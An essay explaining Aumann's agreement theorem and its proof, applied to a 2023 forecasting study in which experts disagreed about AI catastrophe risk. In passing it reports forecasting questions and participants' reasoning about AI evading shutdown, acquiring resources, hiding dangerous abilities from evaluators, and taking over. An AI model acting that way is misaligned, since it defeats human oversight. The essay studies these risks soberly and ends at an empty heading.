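# Agreement theorems and why honest reasoners about AI risk still disagree

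## What the agreement theorem says and what it assumes

Agreement theorems are results in probability theory and economics about when rational people can hold different probabilities for the same event. The first appeared in Robert Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). The paper proved that two people who start from the same beliefs must have the same probability for an event if each knows the other's probability, in a particularly strong sense of "know". Such people cannot "agree to disagree", even if they have different evidence and never show it to each other.

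Economists have mostly applied the theorem to games and markets, but it is also useful for finding out why a disagreement persists. When two thoughtful people have talked a question through and still give different probabilities, at least one of the theorem's assumptions fails. For example, informed people have argued at length about the risk that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, and their probabilities still differ, some by a factor of more than a hundred.

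### States, partitions and estimates

A state of the world is one complete way things might be. For one roll of a die there are six states, one for each face. An event is a set of states, so "the roll is even" is the set {2, 4, 6}. In a dispute about AI risk, a state would have to specify much more, including whether the catastrophe happens and what each person in the dispute has read, seen and heard.

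Suppose a referee secretly rolls a die, then tells Alice whether the number is in the lower or upper half and tells Bob whether it is at most 4. Alice's hint divides the states into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and she cannot tell apart the states within a group. This division is her information partition, and the groups are its cells. Bob's partition has the cells {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6}. Experiments can also produce partitions. The textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) describes two scientists who agree on the possibilities and then run different experiments, each of which divides the possibilities in its own way.

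A person knows an event when every state in their cell belongs to that event. If the roll is 1, Alice's cell is {1, 2, 3}, so she knows that the roll is below 4 but not whether it is odd. The true state always lies in a person's own cell, so nobody in the model ever "knows" something false, which is already an idealisation.

A person's prior is the probabilities they assign to the states before receiving any private information. For a fair die, it gives each face 1/6. A posterior, or estimate, is the probability they assign to an event after conditioning on what they know. Here they do this by discarding the states outside their cell and rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. After a roll of 1, Alice's estimate for an even number is 1/3, because one of her three remaining states is even, and Bob's is 1/2, because two of his four are.

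The common prior assumption is that people with the same information would assign the same probabilities. Alice and Bob satisfy it if both think the die is fair. If Bob instead thought it was loaded towards six, they would not share a prior and could disagree even after hearing the same hints.

### Mutual knowledge and common knowledge

An event is mutual knowledge if everyone knows it, even if they do not know that the others do. Suppose again that the roll is 1, and consider the event "the roll is not a six". Alice's cell is {1, 2, 3} and Bob's is {1, 2, 3, 4}, so both know it. Alice also knows that Bob knows it, because he would have the same cell in all three of the states she considers possible. But Bob does not know that Alice knows it, because for all he knows the roll is 4, in which case her cell would be {4, 5, 6}, which includes a six.

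An event is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The simplest way to create common knowledge is a public announcement. Suppose the referee tells Alice and Bob together that the roll is not a six. Neither learns anything new about the die. But if the roll were 4, Alice's cell would now be {4, 5}, and she would know that it is not a six. Bob can therefore be sure that she knows, and every later statement in the sequence is also true.

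A long but finite chain of "I know that you know" is no substitute for common knowledge. In a game the economist Ariel Rubinstein devised in 1989, two players need to coordinate, and their computers confirm each other's messages back and forth, with a small chance that any message gets lost. However many confirmations arrive, the last one is always unconfirmed, and fully rational players act as if no message had come at all.

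Nobody can check an endless chain link by link, so Aumann gave an equivalent definition in terms of partitions. We start with a set containing only the true state. We add every state that Alice cannot tell apart from it, then every state that Bob cannot tell apart from any of those, and keep alternating between them until neither adds a new state. In the die example before the announcement, the set starts with 1. Alice's cell adds 2 and 3, Bob's cell adds 4, and Alice's other cell adds 5 and 6, so the set covers every state. After the announcement, the set stops growing at {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}.

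The resulting set, C, is the smallest event that is common knowledge at the true state, and any other event is common knowledge exactly when it contains all of C. By construction, C is both a union of whole cells of Alice's and a union of whole cells of Bob's. The proof of the theorem uses little more than this property.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose Alice and Bob have a common prior. If it is common knowledge between them that Alice assigns an event probability a and that Bob assigns it probability b, then a = b.

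For the proof, write E for the event and P for the common prior, and assume that no cell has probability zero.

1. C is a union of Alice's cells. Call them F₁, F₂, …, Fₙ. They do not overlap, and together they make up C.
2. It is common knowledge that Alice's estimate is a. Whatever is common knowledge holds at every state in C, so Alice's estimate would be a in every one of these cells, not only in the one she is actually in. Hence P(E and Fᵢ) = a × P(Fᵢ) for each i.
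3. Add these equations up. The left-hand sides sum to P(E and C), the right-hand sides to a × P(C). Dividing by P(C) gives a = P(E given C).
4. C is also a union of Bob's cells, and his estimate is b in every one of them. The same addition gives b = P(E given C).
5. Both estimates equal the same number, so they equal each other.

The online essay *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement* offers an intuition for the addition in step 3. Suppose Alice knew only C, and also knew that whatever she learned next, her estimate would be a. Then her estimate should already be a. Common knowledge of her estimate puts an outside observer in the same position, so the observer's estimate should also be a. The same reasoning applies to Bob's estimate, so Alice's and Bob's estimates must be equal.

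The proof uses the common prior only at the end, where Alice and Bob must have the same value for P(E given C). Axiom Math's *Agree to Disagree*, a public repository from 2026, contains a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, Scott Aaronson credits the work to the economist Scott Kominers and a group at the startup Axiom Math. In the comments on Aaronson's post, the reader Michael Frank Martin pointed out that the checked proof requires the two people's priors to agree only on the probability of the event given C.

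Fortune covered the same work under the headline *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026), which is too strong. By Fortune's own account, the software flagged an assumption that Aumann had stated without proving, and the economists Kominers consulted were not surprised by it. The theorem still holds, and a machine has now verified a proof of it.

Martin's observation has a consequence for real disputes. Suppose Alice and Bob have different priors, and their estimates, a and b, are common knowledge. Steps 1 to 4 still hold, each with that person's own prior. So a is the estimate Alice would give if she knew only what is common knowledge between them, and b is the estimate Bob would give in that position. Private evidence therefore can't explain the difference between a and b. If both sides reason as the model requires, neither can correctly explain a long-standing,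 fully public disagreement by saying "I have seen things that you haven't."

### Knowing each other's estimates is not enough

Common knowledge of the estimates is a stronger condition than each person knowing the other's estimate. Aumann gave an example in which two people with a common prior know each other's estimates and still differ. There are four equally likely states, α, β, γ and δ, and the event they are estimating consists of α and δ. Alice cannot tell α from β, or γ from δ. Bob can recognise δ but cannot tell the other three apart.

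| State | In the event? | Alice's cell | Alice's estimate | Bob's cell | Bob's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | yes | {α, β} | 1/2 | {α, β, γ} | 1/3 |
| β | no | {α, β} | 1/2 | {α, β, γ} | 1/3 |
| γ | no | {γ, δ} | 1/2 | {α, β, γ} | 1/3 |
| δ | yes | {γ, δ} | 1/2 | {δ} | 1 |

Suppose the true state is α. Alice's estimate is then 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3. Alice considers α and β possible, and Bob's estimate is 1/3 in both, so she knows his estimate. Bob considers α, β and γ possible, and Alice's estimate is 1/2 in all three, so he knows hers.

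Bob, however, cannot rule out γ. At γ, Alice could not rule out δ, where Bob would be certain of the event. So for all Bob knows, Alice is unsure whether his estimate is 1/3 or 1. His estimate is therefore mutual knowledge but not common knowledge. In the proof, C is the full set of four states, and step 4 fails because Bob's estimate, unlike Alice's, is not the same throughout C. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* has a similar example, in which two people disagree about an event and know that they disagree, without breaking any rule of probability.

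Two people who have each privately looked up the other's published estimate are in much the same position as Alice and Bob. If they then told each other their estimates directly, the announcements themselves would be new information, and the estimates might change.

### Estimates as evidence

Aumann's coin example shows how Alice's and Bob's probabilities would move. A coin has an unknown bias, and Alice and Bob begin by treating every possible bias as equally likely. The event is that the next toss comes up heads. Someone who has seen h heads in n tosses assigns it a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2), so someone who has seen no tosses assigns it 1/2.

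Each of them makes one toss in private. Alice gets heads and moves to 2/3, and Bob gets tails and moves to 1/3. Then they tell each other these two numbers and nothing else. Since each knows that the other has made exactly one toss, each can infer that 2/3 came from a head and 1/3 from a tail. Both then know of one head and one tail, so they agree on 2/4, or 1/2.

In a harder version, neither person knows how many tosses the other has made. Say Alice gets three heads in four tosses, so her estimate is 4/6, or 2/3. Bob gets two heads in four tosses, so his is 3/6, or 1/2. Bob can't tell whether Alice's 2/3 came from one toss that landed heads, from four tosses or from a longer series, and Alice can't tell how many tosses produced Bob's 1/2. Each has to guess how much evidence the other has, so each may give more weight to their own. If they pooled their evidence, they would count five heads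 in eight tosses and settle on 6/10. If they share only their estimates, both have reason to revise, but one round of revision may not bring them to the same number. Aumann inferred from his theorem that they would keep announcing and revising their estimates until they were equal, a process that the economists John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis later worked out in full.

Arguments about AI look much more like this version than the one with a single toss each. Someone who hears "10 per cent" has to guess whether the estimate is based on years of work or an afternoon's reading.

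Alice can learn from Bob's number only if she also knows which observations would have led him to which number. The Game Theory Society's *Special issue of Games and Economic Behavior in honor of 50 years* includes this condition in its statement of the theorem, as the requirement that the information partitions are common knowledge. Aumann argued in 1976 that the condition requires no extra assumption. A state is a complete description of the world, so it already includes how each person gets their information, and any doubt about what Bob has seen is doubt about which state is the true one. In the coin example, one would add the number of tosses to the description of each state. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it makes the assumption of a shared prior much stronger. Alice and Bob now need the same starting probabilities about the coin and also about how many tosses each of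 them was likely to get. Two people arguing about AI would likewise need to agree on what anybody in the other's position would probably have read, noticed and overlooked.

### How Aumann has read the result

The theorem grew out of a correction to Aumann's earlier work, as he told the finance professors Berk and van Binsbergen (2022) on their podcast. In the early 1970s he had published a paper on games in which both players could gain by acting on different probabilities for an event such as the next presidential election. He later began to wonder whether two people could hold different probabilities and know that they did. While discussing this at Stanford with the economists Kenneth Arrow and Frank Hahn, he realized that they could not. He worked out the result a few days later, and it left part of the earlier paper empty. He thought it too simple to publish until Arrow told him to publish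 it.

Aumann observed in the 1976 paper that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree heartily about probabilities. This might count as evidence against common priors, and so against the economist John Harsanyi's argument that differences in probability should come only from differences in information. Aumann did not think the evidence conclusive, because people who respect each other's intelligence may still attribute errors to each other. He had in mind the systematic biases that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had described in 1974. He also passed on Tversky's suggestion that people may disregard information that is unpleasant or does not fit what they already think.

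Ascribed errors can explain disagreement even when nobody is biased. It is enough for Alice to suspect that Bob is biased, or for Bob to think that she might suspect it. In either case, the estimates are no longer the evidence they are in the coin example, where hearing the other person's estimate is as good as seeing a toss.

In 2022, van Binsbergen asked Aumann why people disagree so much despite having so much data. Aumann answered that they are striving for different goals, and added that more data can make matters worse because everyone finds more that fits their own view. The theorem concerns probabilities, not choices, so goals play no direct part in it. A farmer who hopes for rain and a bride who dreads it should still give the same chance of rain. Goals can matter indirectly if they lead people to announce something other than what they believe, or if they affect what people notice.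 Aumann's remark about data suggests an effect on what people notice, and it is close to what Tversky had told him almost fifty years before.

In the same conversation, van Binsbergen objected that people cannot pass on some kinds of information, such as lived experience. Aumann replied that the theorem does not require them to. In his example, one person gives a president a 25 per cent chance of re-election and another says 90 per cent. The first doesn't move, but the second comes down to 80 per cent, reasoning that the first must have some basis for the lower estimate. The first never has to explain that basis. This matters for AI risk, where people on both sides often appeal to a feel for the technology, or for how forecasts tend to go wrong, that they find hard to put into words. If the theorem's other conditions hold, being unable to explain a hunch does not justify lasting disagreement.

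Aumann gave another interview in 2025, to James White and Victor Haghani of the investment firm Elm Wealth. According to their written account, he discussed the origin of the idea, common knowledge, and why the large volume of trade in financial markets puzzles economists. (Two people who trade because they expect opposite price movements are openly disagreeing.) In *Can Rational People Truly Disagree?*, White and Haghani (2025) present the theorem as proof that rational, truth-seeking people cannot agree to disagree, and find hope in it for a divided world. This overstates Aumann's result because it leaves out the assumption of a common prior. A shorter notice of the interview by Elm Wealth includes this condition, referring to people "with the same basic assumptions".

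Berk and van Binsbergen make a similar leap when they tell managers that if a meeting ends in disagreement, somebody has made a mistake. Their example is two detectives who name different culprits, but these detectives never err and have had identical training, which takes the place of a common prior. Real managers may not share a prior, and two people with different priors could end a meeting openly disagreeing without either having reasoned badly. Their advice to treat disagreement as a warning sign and look for its cause is still good.

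### The assumptions to check

A reader of Aaronson's anniversary post asked whether two people could just follow the steps and come to agree about tomorrow's rain, or about whether AI will take off suddenly. Aaronson replied that they can try, and that they are guaranteed to succeed if they share a prior, are perfectly honest and rational, know all this about each other, know that they know it, and so on. He clearly thinks this is rare. *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement* likewise concludes that the theorem is less relevant to practice than it first appears. There is good reason to doubt its relevance, because people can reach common knowledge by telling each other everything they have observed, but then they have the same information, and with a common prior they trivially agree. The theorem adds something only when people share less than everything they have observed.

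The theorem can be used to locate the cause of a disagreement even if its conditions are rarely met, as long as we can ask about each one separately. Some of the conditions below are part of Aumann's model, and others are what real people need to reach the situation it describes.

- Both estimates concern the same event. A probability of human extinction by 2100 and a probability that AI "goes badly" can differ without any disagreement.
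- Each person has announced an estimate, and the other has understood it. "A real possibility" could stand for 2 per cent or for 40.
- They have had enough conversation for the estimates to become common knowledge. One exchange of numbers is often too little, as in the coin example with an unknown number of tosses.
- They have enough computing power. In Aumann's model, anyone who knows something also knows everything that follows from it. Berk and van Binsbergen mention the question of whether a very large number is prime: arithmetic settles the answer, and yet somebody who has not done the calculation does not know it.
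- They trust each other's honesty and competence, and this trust is itself common knowledge. The philosopher Harvey Lederman has since argued that this condition hides further assumptions.
- They have a common prior, or at least would give the event the same probability if all they knew was what is common knowledge between them.

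## The AI-risk disagreement to be explained

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI risk and paid them to find out why. The participants estimated the probability of an event with a written definition, shared their estimates with one another, and argued for eight weeks, but their estimates barely moved. This makes the dispute a good test case for the checks, starting with whether both sides were estimating the same event.

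The study followed a 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI experts and generalist forecasters had also failed to persuade each other. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the study's results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in March 2024. They published an article on the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

### Who took part and what they did

The skeptic group consisted of two domain experts and nine superforecasters, who are generalists with an unusually accurate forecasting record on short-run questions. In the 2022 tournament, all eleven had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1 per cent. They had also stood out for their written reasoning and for being easy to work with.

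The concerned group also had eleven members. The organisers expected them to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10 per cent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that funded the study, recommended the first candidates. The organisers then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalist researchers who knew the subject.

Because the organisers chose the two groups for their disagreement, the size of the gap does not show how far apart informed people usually are. The organisers may also have picked people who are hard to persuade, since the skeptics had already taken part in a tournament that rewarded persuasive arguments and still gave estimates below 1 per cent. The concerned participants came largely through the funder and the effective altruism community, where worry about AI is common. With eleven people in each group, one or two can shift the median.

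The skeptics began by reading *Most Important Century*, Holden Karnofsky's essays on why AI could soon transform the world, and other material that Open Philanthropy staff had suggested. Most of them also attended three question sessions with AI risk experts. Both groups debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics' extra reading accounts for some of the difference, but they also chose to spend longer on their forecasts.

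### How far the estimates moved

These were the two groups' estimates of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100:

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Skeptic | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The concerned group's median was 250 times the skeptics' median at the start and still about 170 times as high at the end. Every skeptic's final estimate was lower than that of every member of the concerned group.

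Arguments between participants explain only part of the small change in their estimates. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. Of the other three, one had learned that early humans were less deadly to related species than the participant had thought, one now gave more weight to the possibility that AI would take over without killing everyone, and one gave no reason. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, one made no change, and one corrected a typing error.

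In Aumann's model, another person's estimate is evidence in itself. A few skeptics did treat it that way. One doubled a very low forecast because most participants' forecasts were higher, citing the wisdom of crowds. Another raised their forecast partly because they heard that someone's estimate was much higher than expected. Both also made other changes to their forecasts and ended lower than they had started.

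Clear changes of mind are uncommon in adversarial collaborations, which are joint projects between people who disagree. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, about 34 per cent reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent reported no shift, and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

### Whether the two sides understood each other

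Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: poor engagement with the other side's arguments, different expectations about the years to 2030, different expectations about the long run, and differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

The blogger Scott Alexander and others had suggested that poor engagement might explain the 2022 result. To test this, the organisers asked everyone at the end for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants described the skeptics' case much as the skeptics did: extinction would require many unprecedented things to go wrong, killing everybody is hard, the arguments for the risk are mostly theoretical, and people have managed to control dangerous technologies before. The skeptics listed rapid progress, commercial pressure to be careless, and the difficulty of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers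 intend as arguments for concern. They also listed instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being shut down.

However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics' version of the concerned group's arguments omitted the first one on that group's own list, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right. This argument is close to the center of the dispute, because skeptics tended to get a low probability of extinction by multiplying together the probabilities of the steps it requires, while concerned participants got a low probability of survival in the same way. Some participants also complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against poor engagement "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their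 conclusion, and "moderate" seems right.

### What might change their minds by 2030

If the two groups disagreed mainly about the next few years, learning what happens in those years should bring them together. The organisers and participants therefore collected about 250 ideas for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk. The organisers turned the most promising ideas into 33 questions to forecast in ten minutes each and four to forecast in about an hour each. All but one of the questions would have an answer by about 2030.

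E is the catastrophe and Q is the event in the crux question. Each participant estimated P(E), P(Q) and P(E given Q). These three estimates determine P(E given not Q), because P(E) must be the average of the two conditional probabilities, weighted by P(Q) and P(not Q).

A useful crux has to be uncertain, and its answer has to matter. The study's measure, the "value of information", combines the two:

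P(Q) × D(P(E given Q), P(E)) + P(not Q) × D(P(E given not Q), P(E))

Here D(p, r) is the distance from an old estimate r to a new estimate p, and equals p log(p/r) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − r)). It is zero if the estimate doesn't change, and it gives more weight to changes in estimates near zero than the difference in percentage points does. To put everyone on the same scale, we divide the result by the score for an oracle that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen.

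For example, someone might put the chance of the catastrophe at 20 per cent and the chance of Q at 35 per cent, and would revise the first figure to 28 per cent if Q happened and 15.7 per cent if it did not. For this person, the crux is worth about 2 per cent as much as the oracle, which was typical of the concerned group's better questions. In an example from the study's public data and code, the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab* repository, the crux scores zero because a participant gives a 3 per cent chance of catastrophe whether or not a certain wave of cyberattacks happens.

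Six questions scored zero for the median person in both groups, including whether the US economy would grow by at least 4 per cent a year to 2030 and whether the government would require tests of AI systems before release. People often raise such questions in arguments about AI risk, but the answers would not have changed most of these participants' views.

One of the best cruxes for bringing the sides together concerned METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Would METR or a similar group conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory? Rosenberg and colleagues show the effect on the pair of participants with the median score, under the pseudonyms Yael (concerned) and Blake (skeptic):

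| | Yael | Blake | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the METR finding | 31.5% | 15% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 |
| Risk if METR finds the abilities | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 |
| Risk if it does not | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 |

To calculate the expected gap, the study combined Yael's and Blake's probabilities for the METR finding by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives about 22 per cent. Weighting the two possible gaps by this probability gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, 1.0 less than now. The published reduction is 1.2 points because the study measured disagreement with a logarithmic distance like D. On that scale the expected disagreement falls by 5.35 per cent, which is 1.2 points of the current 22.7-point gap.

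The reduction comes entirely from the case in which METR finds nothing and Yael becomes slightly less worried. If METR does find the abilities, Yael becomes more worried, Blake's estimate hardly changes, and the gap between them in percentage points grows. Other skeptics would have reacted more strongly than Blake. The median skeptic would have raised their estimate from 0.1 to 1 per cent, but thought there was only a 1 per cent chance that METR would find the abilities.

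Someone with a low estimate of AI risk cannot consistently think that any crux is likely to raise it a lot. At 0.1 per cent, for example, they can give at most a 10 per cent chance to later rising above 1 per cent, because a higher chance would make their average future estimate exceed 0.1 per cent. One skeptic in the study thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that they would change their forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards. They concluded by this rule that the forecast was too low and raised it tenfold.

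The Forecasting Research Institute adds that if a single question could settle a large disagreement, the people involved would probably disagree less already. But the full report describes a hypothetical pair who put the risk at 1 and 40 per cent and differ almost entirely over whether AI will soon transform the economy. The low scores are therefore a finding about these participants and questions. Better questions may exist, 2030 is early for a forecast about 2100, and nobody estimated the combined effect of several surprises.

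The forecasts behind the scores are also unstable. On a question about AI causing two large and escalating disasters, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk if this happened was 37 per cent after ten minutes' thought and 17 per cent after an hour's. Concerned participants expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the study because of the political response to AI.

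### Whom they trusted, and how they reasoned

For each group, the most informative question that would be resolved by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics would learn most from a rise in superforecasters' estimates. The concerned group would learn most if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved theirs. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not have changed their own estimates at all. So few of the skeptics treated these researchers' estimates as evidence, whereas the coin example depends on each person treating the other's estimate as evidence.

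Rosenberg and colleagues connect this to differences in worldview. The skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group tended to start from what has happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived. The concerned group also tended to put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. The evidence is mostly what participants wrote in discussion, so it is only suggestive. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that trusting long arguments counts as a worldview only if the concerned group does so on other subjects too. Another thought that anyone who predicts a break with history must argue from theory, because the precedents favour the other side. If the two groups do differ in worldview, those differences may be differences in priors.

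### Were they estimating the same event?

On paper, the forecasters who disagreed were answering the same question. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse" that began before 2100. A collapse meant that world output would stay below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. AI would count as the cause if more than 80 per cent of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers believed that the catastrophe would not have happened without AI developments after 2022.

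Some people object that an AI takeover might not meet this definition. AI systems could seize control of every government and kill billions of people, yet several million people might survive and the economy might keep growing. Many people would call that an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have permanently lost control of its future. The concerned participant who gave more weight to this kind of outcome lowered their estimate from 65 to 55 per cent and put about 10 per cent on a takeover without extinction. Under a broader definition, their estimate would have stayed at about 65 per cent.

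Since both groups had the same text, the narrow definition cannot by itself explain why they differed. It could still exaggerate the dispute if the skeptics expected terrible outcomes that fell just short of it. The organisers asked about several broader events, which makes it possible to see what happens to the gap:

| Event | Concerned median | Skeptic median | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
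| Existential catastrophe by 2100 (final estimates) | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 | 167 |
| AI causes over 60% of people to die within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 31 | 32 |
| Any of several severe outcomes from AI before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27.4 | 4.6 |
| Any of the same outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 10 | 1.3 |

The severe outcomes in the last two rows are extinction, a halving of the population, and a fall in well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale in the median country. (The median country's score was about 5.7 when the study took place.)

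Rosenberg and colleagues describe the forecasts on 60 per cent of people dying as closer than those on existential catastrophe. They are closer as a ratio but further apart in percentage points. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention may care more about the ratio, but some of the later theorems define agreement as probabilities that differ by no more than ε. By that standard, broadening the event while keeping the 2100 deadline widened the disagreement, and only the longer time span brought the groups together.

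Despite their near-agreement over a thousand years, the groups also feared different outcomes. Participants gave separate probabilities for each severe outcome before 2100. If we add up each group's medians, which is only a rough guide, extinction accounts for about two thirds of the concerned group's total and less than 1 per cent of the skeptics'. The skeptics were thinking mostly of lives made miserable, for example by a surveillance state, or of a population crash from which people recover. The widest gap was over AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100, to which the concerned group gave a median probability of 12 per cent and the skeptics 0.02 per cent.

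The groups also spread the risk very differently over time. The concerned group put 35 per cent on a severe outcome before 2100, 3 per cent on the following century and 1 per cent on the eight centuries after that. For the same periods, the skeptics put 7.6, 12 and 20 per cent. Both groups gave about a 90 per cent chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100. But when asked by what year AI would have displaced humans as the main force determining the future, the concerned group gave a median answer of 2045 and the skeptics 2450. Three of the eleven skeptics answered "never".

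Skeptics said that capable AI could take a long time to become dominant because some important tasks would still need people, robots would lag behind software, and societies might choose not to deploy the most powerful systems. These different expectations about the long run are the study's best-supported explanation for the disagreement. They are differences in belief about the world that no change of wording would remove.

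### When the disagreement is about something else

Two people can mean the same thing by "catastrophe", agree on how AI might cause one, and still give different probabilities for it. Suppose Alice and Bob agree that the risk is 10 per cent if AI progress is fast and 1 per cent if it is slow. Alice thinks fast progress is 80 per cent likely, and Bob thinks it is 10 per cent likely. Alice's overall risk estimate is then 8.2 per cent, and Bob's is 1.9 per cent.

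- Alice's total is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1% = 8.2%.
- Bob's total is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.9%.

Alice and Bob already agree about whether AI systems would turn against people, so arguing about that won't resolve their disagreement. They need to discuss the speed of progress, and the theorem's assumptions should be checked for the event of fast progress. Their difference would look even larger if Alice quoted her 10 per cent for fast progress while Bob quoted his total, because they would be giving probabilities for different things without noticing.

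If both sides agree on the risk under fast progress and the risk under slow progress, each side's total is a weighted average of the two. In this example, the totals must therefore lie between 1 and 10 per cent and can differ by at most a factor of ten. To produce the study's final medians in this way, both sides would have to agree that the risk is at least 20 per cent if progress is fast and at most 0.12 per cent if it is slow.

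The one crux with a later date was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in some year before 2070, which is a fair proxy for fast progress. The concerned and skeptical groups gave this median probabilities of 43 and 2 per cent. Their median probabilities of catastrophe were 26 and 0.5 per cent if such growth occurred, and 19.75 and 0.10 per cent if it did not. Settling the growth question would therefore have left most of the disagreement in place.

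However, participants may have pictured different worlds when they answered. Ten of the 22 thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no effect. One concerned participant took the growth as a sign of AI powerful enough to be dangerous. Another noticed that the small print excluded output from AI outside human control, and inferred that people had learned to control powerful AI.

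The METR question divided people in the same way. If the tests found the dangerous abilities, a concerned participant would have lowered their estimate from 60 to 3 per cent, reasoning that a hostile system clever enough to have those abilities would probably hide them. A skeptic would have raised theirs from 0.02 to 5 per cent, and so become the more worried of the two. In a real dispute, then, it helps to ask each person how the event would most likely come about, as well as to agree on a definition.

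In casual argument, differences in wording can explain almost any gap. The skeptics' median was 0.12 per cent for an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 30 per cent for a severe outcome within a thousand years, a factor of 250 between two things that people might both call "AI going badly". But the participants in this study shared a definition and a deadline, and the two groups' medians were still about 20 points or more apart for every event in the table with a 2100 deadline, so wording can't explain most of that gap.

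## Exchanging estimates until they agree

Wording does not explain most of the gap in the Forecasting Research Institute study, so the next question is whether the participants had talked enough. Aumann's theorem applies once two people's estimates are common knowledge, but it does not cover how they become common knowledge. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) shows that two people with a common prior and finite information partitions will reach the same estimate if they keep announcing their estimates and revising them, even if neither mentions any evidence.

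### The procedure

Suppose Alice speaks first.

1. Alice announces her estimate.
2. For each state, Bob works out what Alice would have announced in that state. He discards every state in which she would have announced a different number.
3. Bob recomputes his estimate from the states left in his cell and announces it.
4. Alice discards every state in which Bob would have announced a different number, recomputes her estimate and replies.
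5. They continue until neither can learn anything from the other's announcements.

Let B(ω) be Bob's cell at the true state ω, and let a(ω) be Alice's estimate there. After her announcement, his cell shrinks to B(ω) ∩ {ω′ : a(ω′) = a(ω)}. Bob treats Alice's number as evidence about the state, and keeps only the states in which she would have announced it. Aaronson calls this the economists' "standard protocol" in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2004).

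Aumann's four-state example illustrates the procedure. Alice and Bob estimate the probability of the event {α, δ}, and the true state is α. Alice can tell only whether the state is in {α, β} or {γ, δ}, and Bob can tell only whether it is in {α, β, γ} or {δ}.

| Announcement | States it rules out | States left |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: 1/2 | None, because she would say 1/2 in every state | α, β, γ, δ |
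| Bob: 1/3 | δ, where he would have said 1 | α, β, γ |
| Alice: 1/2 | γ, where she would now have said 0 | α, β |
| Bob: 1/2 | None | α, β |

Alice says 1/2 twice, but Bob learns something only the second time. Once Bob has said 1/3, they both know that the state is not δ. If it were γ, Alice would now be certain that the event had not happened. Because she repeats 1/2, Bob can rule out γ, and he changes his estimate to 1/2. In a transcript, it would look as if Alice had ignored Bob and he had given in to her.

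### Why the exchange must end

For the proof, we arrange the states in a grid, with a row for each of Alice's cells and a column for each of Bob's. The grid is finite because the partitions are finite. When Alice announces an estimate, both of them can cross out every row in which she would have announced a different one. When Bob announces an estimate, they can cross out columns in the same way.

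1. Suppose Bob has just announced b. Every column still in the grid gives him the estimate b, because they have crossed out the others.
2. Alice now announces a. If this lets them cross out a row, the grid shrinks, which can happen only finitely many times.
3. If it does not, every remaining row gives Alice the estimate a. The grid has not changed, so every remaining column still gives Bob the estimate b.
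4. Both estimates are now common knowledge, so by Aumann's theorem a = b.

The same argument works with Alice and Bob swapped, so every announcement after the first either shrinks the grid or shows that they have agreed. *Rational Dialogs* (Polemarchakis, 2016) gives a similar proof, where the number of rounds is at most the number of Alice's cells.

Without finite partitions, the exchange can go on for ever. *Learning to agree over large state spaces* (Crescenzi, 2021) describes three people who each have partial information about a whole number. They keep telling each other "I do not know the number", and it takes infinitely many rounds before one of them can work it out. They learn from each round even though their answers match, because there is always some other number for which one of them would have answered differently. Matching answers end the learning only when they would match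 in every state that is still possible.

### Repeating conflicting numbers

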